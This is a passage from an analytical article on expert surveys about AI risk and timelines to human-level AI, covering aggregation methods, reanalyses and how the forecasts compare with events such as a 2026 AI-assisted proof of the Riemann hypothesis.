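Surveys by other teams are a better test. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Of these, 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw them as roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. Misinformation was the most common concern, as it was in the AI Impacts survey. But the response rate was only 4%, and Grace notes that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. The result also can't confirm or refute the 5% figure from the AI Impacts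 survey, because a researcher who expects the benefits to outweigh the risks may still see a small chance of catastrophe.

A 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues came closer to the question. In it, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe need not mean extinction, and only about 5% of the target group took part. But a different team, using different wording, also found that a large minority of researchers took the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

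The evidence for the 5% figure is weaker, since the AI experts questioned by Karger and colleagues and the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues in 2019 both gave lower medians. The 2019 survey wasn't fully independent of the 2016 one, because Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had also co-authored the paper on the 2016 results. Piper was right that the concern among researchers was no accident, but three surveys from AI Impacts could not establish that 5% was the right number.

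## How far the forecasts for human-level AI moved, and how they have fared

The median estimate of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% in all three surveys, but respondents changed their minds a good deal about when human-level AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues report these years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and for full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation:

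| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

(An appendix to the same paper has 2138 in place of 2136.)

The forecast date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the 2022 figure was unusually late and came from only 202 answers. Compared with 2016, the 2023 date for FAOL was about 20 years earlier. The dates for a 10% chance were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016.

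### How the answers became a date

The year 2047 was calculated from the respondents' answers, and few of them may have given that year themselves. Each answer consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents filled in the years for set probabilities, and the other half filled in the probabilities for set years.

The researchers then fitted a smooth gamma curve, whose shape depends on two numbers, to each person's three points to show how that person's probability rose over time. They averaged these curves year by year. If *Fᵢ*(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability of HLMI by year *t*, the combined forecast for that year is (*F₁*(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)) / *n*, and the headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

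An average of this kind can describe a view that nobody holds. If one researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive by 2035 and another is certain that it won't arrive before 2200, the average gives a 50% chance that it will have arrived by any year in between. Some respondents wrote "never", which the team entered as 100 million years, though the exact number made no difference to the result.

### Evidence that opinion shifted

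The change in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 was too large to be chance. Among people who answered in years, the expected time until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence fell by about 12 years, with a plausible range of roughly 8 to 17. For full automation of labor, it fell by about 38 years, with a wider range of 13 to 62. These figures exclude the most extreme answers at both ends.

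The venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 can't explain much of the change either. Forecasts for HLMI from researchers who published there differed by only about three months from those of researchers at the two original conferences. Their forecasts for FAOL differed by about six years, which is small compared with the 48-year drop.

The results for individual tasks also fit a real change of mind. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the forecasts for seven moved by a statistically significant amount among people who answered in years, compared with the one or two that chance alone would produce. All seven moved earlier, and five involved language, such as transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions and writing a bestseller. The expected date for automating AI researchers came about 22 years closer, while the date for truck drivers hardly moved. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two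 surveys, and respondents seem to have revised their forecasts most for tasks where they had just seen progress.

### Reasons for caution

On average, forecasts for the 32 repeated tasks moved only 1.0 year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers really expected human-level AI 13 years sooner, one would expect their forecasts for the steps along the way to move further than that. Part of the explanation is that respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those forecasts could not move 13 years earlier. Even proportionally, though, the expected wait for HLMI shrank by about a third, and the wait for a typical task probably shrank by less.

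Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys. This is weaker evidence of disappointment with AI than it looks, because the researchers kept every task on the list, including any that AI could already do, and asked how many years remained. If respondents in 2016 correctly predicted that AI would manage a task in 2020, respondents in 2023 still could not give a date in the past, so the forecast would appear to have slipped.

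Researchers' forecasts have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, includes a group of people who answered the 2016 survey and were asked again in 2019. The year by which their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, a delay about as large as the 13-year advance that came afterward. That advance may therefore reflect a real change of opinion that won't last.

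The format of the question made a 17-year difference to the forecasts, more than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. People who answered in years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who answered in probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have agreed. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. They point out that even 34 years is less than the 37 that remained on the combined 2022 forecast, which supports a shift towards earlier dates.

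The even-odds date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues suggest in their preprint that respondents may have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Asking about jobs at all seems to have pushed the dates back. Respondents also gave later even-odds dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI, although a machine that outperforms people at every task would outperform surgeons at surgery.

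A rougher method gave a result closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Most respondents thought progress had sped up during their careers, so 19 years may be too long. However, reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, is a much smaller achievement than reaching it in every area.

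### Adamczewski's combined forecast

In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 data. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question and pooled the answers with equal weight. On this analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073, and an 80% chance by 2103. The HLMI forecast alone had given a 50% chance by 2047.

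Most of that difference comes from including FAOL, but Adamczewski also took the median of the individual curves in each year rather than the mean, which the original team used. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are, so the combined curve starts lower and ends higher. Under the original method, HLMI alone reached 80% only in 2110, later than the pooled figure of 2103. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and "moderate" confidence in the pooling, so neither 2073 nor 2047 is a definitive answer.

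The gamma curves mattered less. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

Respondents disagreed widely about timing. For automation by 2048, a quarter gave less than a 1% chance and a quarter gave more than 60%. For full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100, answers clustered near zero and near certainty. Some of this spread comes from differences in question wording, as Adamczewski acknowledges, but much of it remains among answers to the same question. Researchers may not know how divided they are. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine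 intelligence, only 10% answered "a lot".

One can object that pooling answers to two different questions answers neither, especially if respondents really did think occupations were harder to automate than tasks. Adamczewski replies that the original team already pooled the two answer formats, which also gave very different results. A practical argument for pooling is that people who are given two dates tend to repeat only one. Among 20 works citing the preprint, Adamczewski found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

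### What Piper's readers missed

Piper avoided that mistake by giving no dates, but without the forecasts, her readers couldn't tell whether the researchers were thinking of a danger in the next decade or the next century. They also couldn't tell that the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, three years after the article came out.

The dates would also have complicated her argument from consistency. She stressed how closely the three surveys agreed about extinction, but the same respondents had just brought their HLMI forecast forward by 13 years. Still, they would have strengthened her main conclusion. A small change of wording moves the forecast by 69 years, so researchers can hardly have a settled view of when these machines will arrive. That gap is better evidence of deep uncertainty than most of the figures she quoted, but she would have needed to print both dates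 and explain it, since 2047 alone would have misled people.

### The forecasts against events

By December 2026, most of the survey's dates still lay in the future. The clearest evidence so far concerns mathematics, which respondents expected to be among the slowest areas. They thought 33 of the 39 tasks would have at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The preprint gives these times for the other six:

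| Task for AI | Years from 2023 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write the paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |

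In the full wording of the last task, an AI receives a list of long-standing problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and must "solve one without more input from humans". The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems in mathematics. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". The proof, made with Anthropic's language model Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's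 most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checking programs by the next day. OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September.

The Riemann proof came 24 years before the date the survey forecast, but it doesn't meet the condition about human input. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that the result took months of expert guidance and that current AI could not have done it alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes steering the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

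On a strict reading, then, this proof does not complete the task. But the survey's test was looser in another respect, because it counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to. For the 2050 forecast to be about right, AI would have to keep needing the mathematician for more than two more decades. That is possible, but it seems unlikely now that AI has contributed so much to a proof that people had sought for more than 160 years.

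The task about publishable theorems is harder to judge because it requires AI to prove them "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with them, whereas Riemann had supplied this one. Among respondents who answered in years, the forecast for this task hardly moved between 2022 and 2023, while the expected date for a bestselling novel came about six years closer. Researchers apparently thought recent progress was in language and had little bearing on mathematics.

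The surveyed researchers expected AI to write a bestseller 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. That order now looks doubtful at best. An early sign came in 2024. Grace and colleagues note that an annual review of the field published that April still ranked AI below people in competition mathematics, and that three months later the AI system AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

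Other forecasters also expected the Riemann proof much later than it came. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could cause extinction, who said that one week before the announcement forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. That date was nine years too late, though it was 15 years earlier than the survey's date for the broader task.

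People had complained before that forecasts were too slow. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that respondents in 2022 had put several milestones five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. The commenter concluded that the 2016 group had done reasonably well only by luck.

These examples might make the forecasters look worse than a full count would, because AI's successes, such as a famous proof, get more coverage than its continued failure at tasks like wiring a house. A fair score would cover all 39 tasks, including the ones respondents expected too early, and some of them can't be scored yet. Respondents gave at least even odds by 2028 to building a payment website, fine-tuning a language model and imitating a popular musician's songs, so early success at any of these would be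 consistent with the forecast. If HLMI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, that won't show the 10% forecast was wrong, since it implied a 90% chance that HLMI wouldn't arrive by then.

### What experts expected in 2026

More recent forecasts have not all moved earlier. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

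The LEAP experts were more cautious than the 2023 respondents, despite about two and a half more years of progress. Their date of 2050 is close to the 2023 forecast for HLMI, but it is for an easier target. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work. The AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as a person. HLMI includes physical work such as wiring houses and must be cheaper than human workers. The 2050 date also leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance moves the experts' even-odds date to roughly 2057.

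By contrast, Grace and colleagues report that the median date for general AI among users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Definitions of general AI differ again here, which may explain part of the gap with LEAP.

The LEAP panel answered six months before the Riemann proof, and one of its short-term forecasts already looked too slow. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase expected by the end of the year had happened in less than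 three weeks, though only in software, where progress has been easiest to measure.
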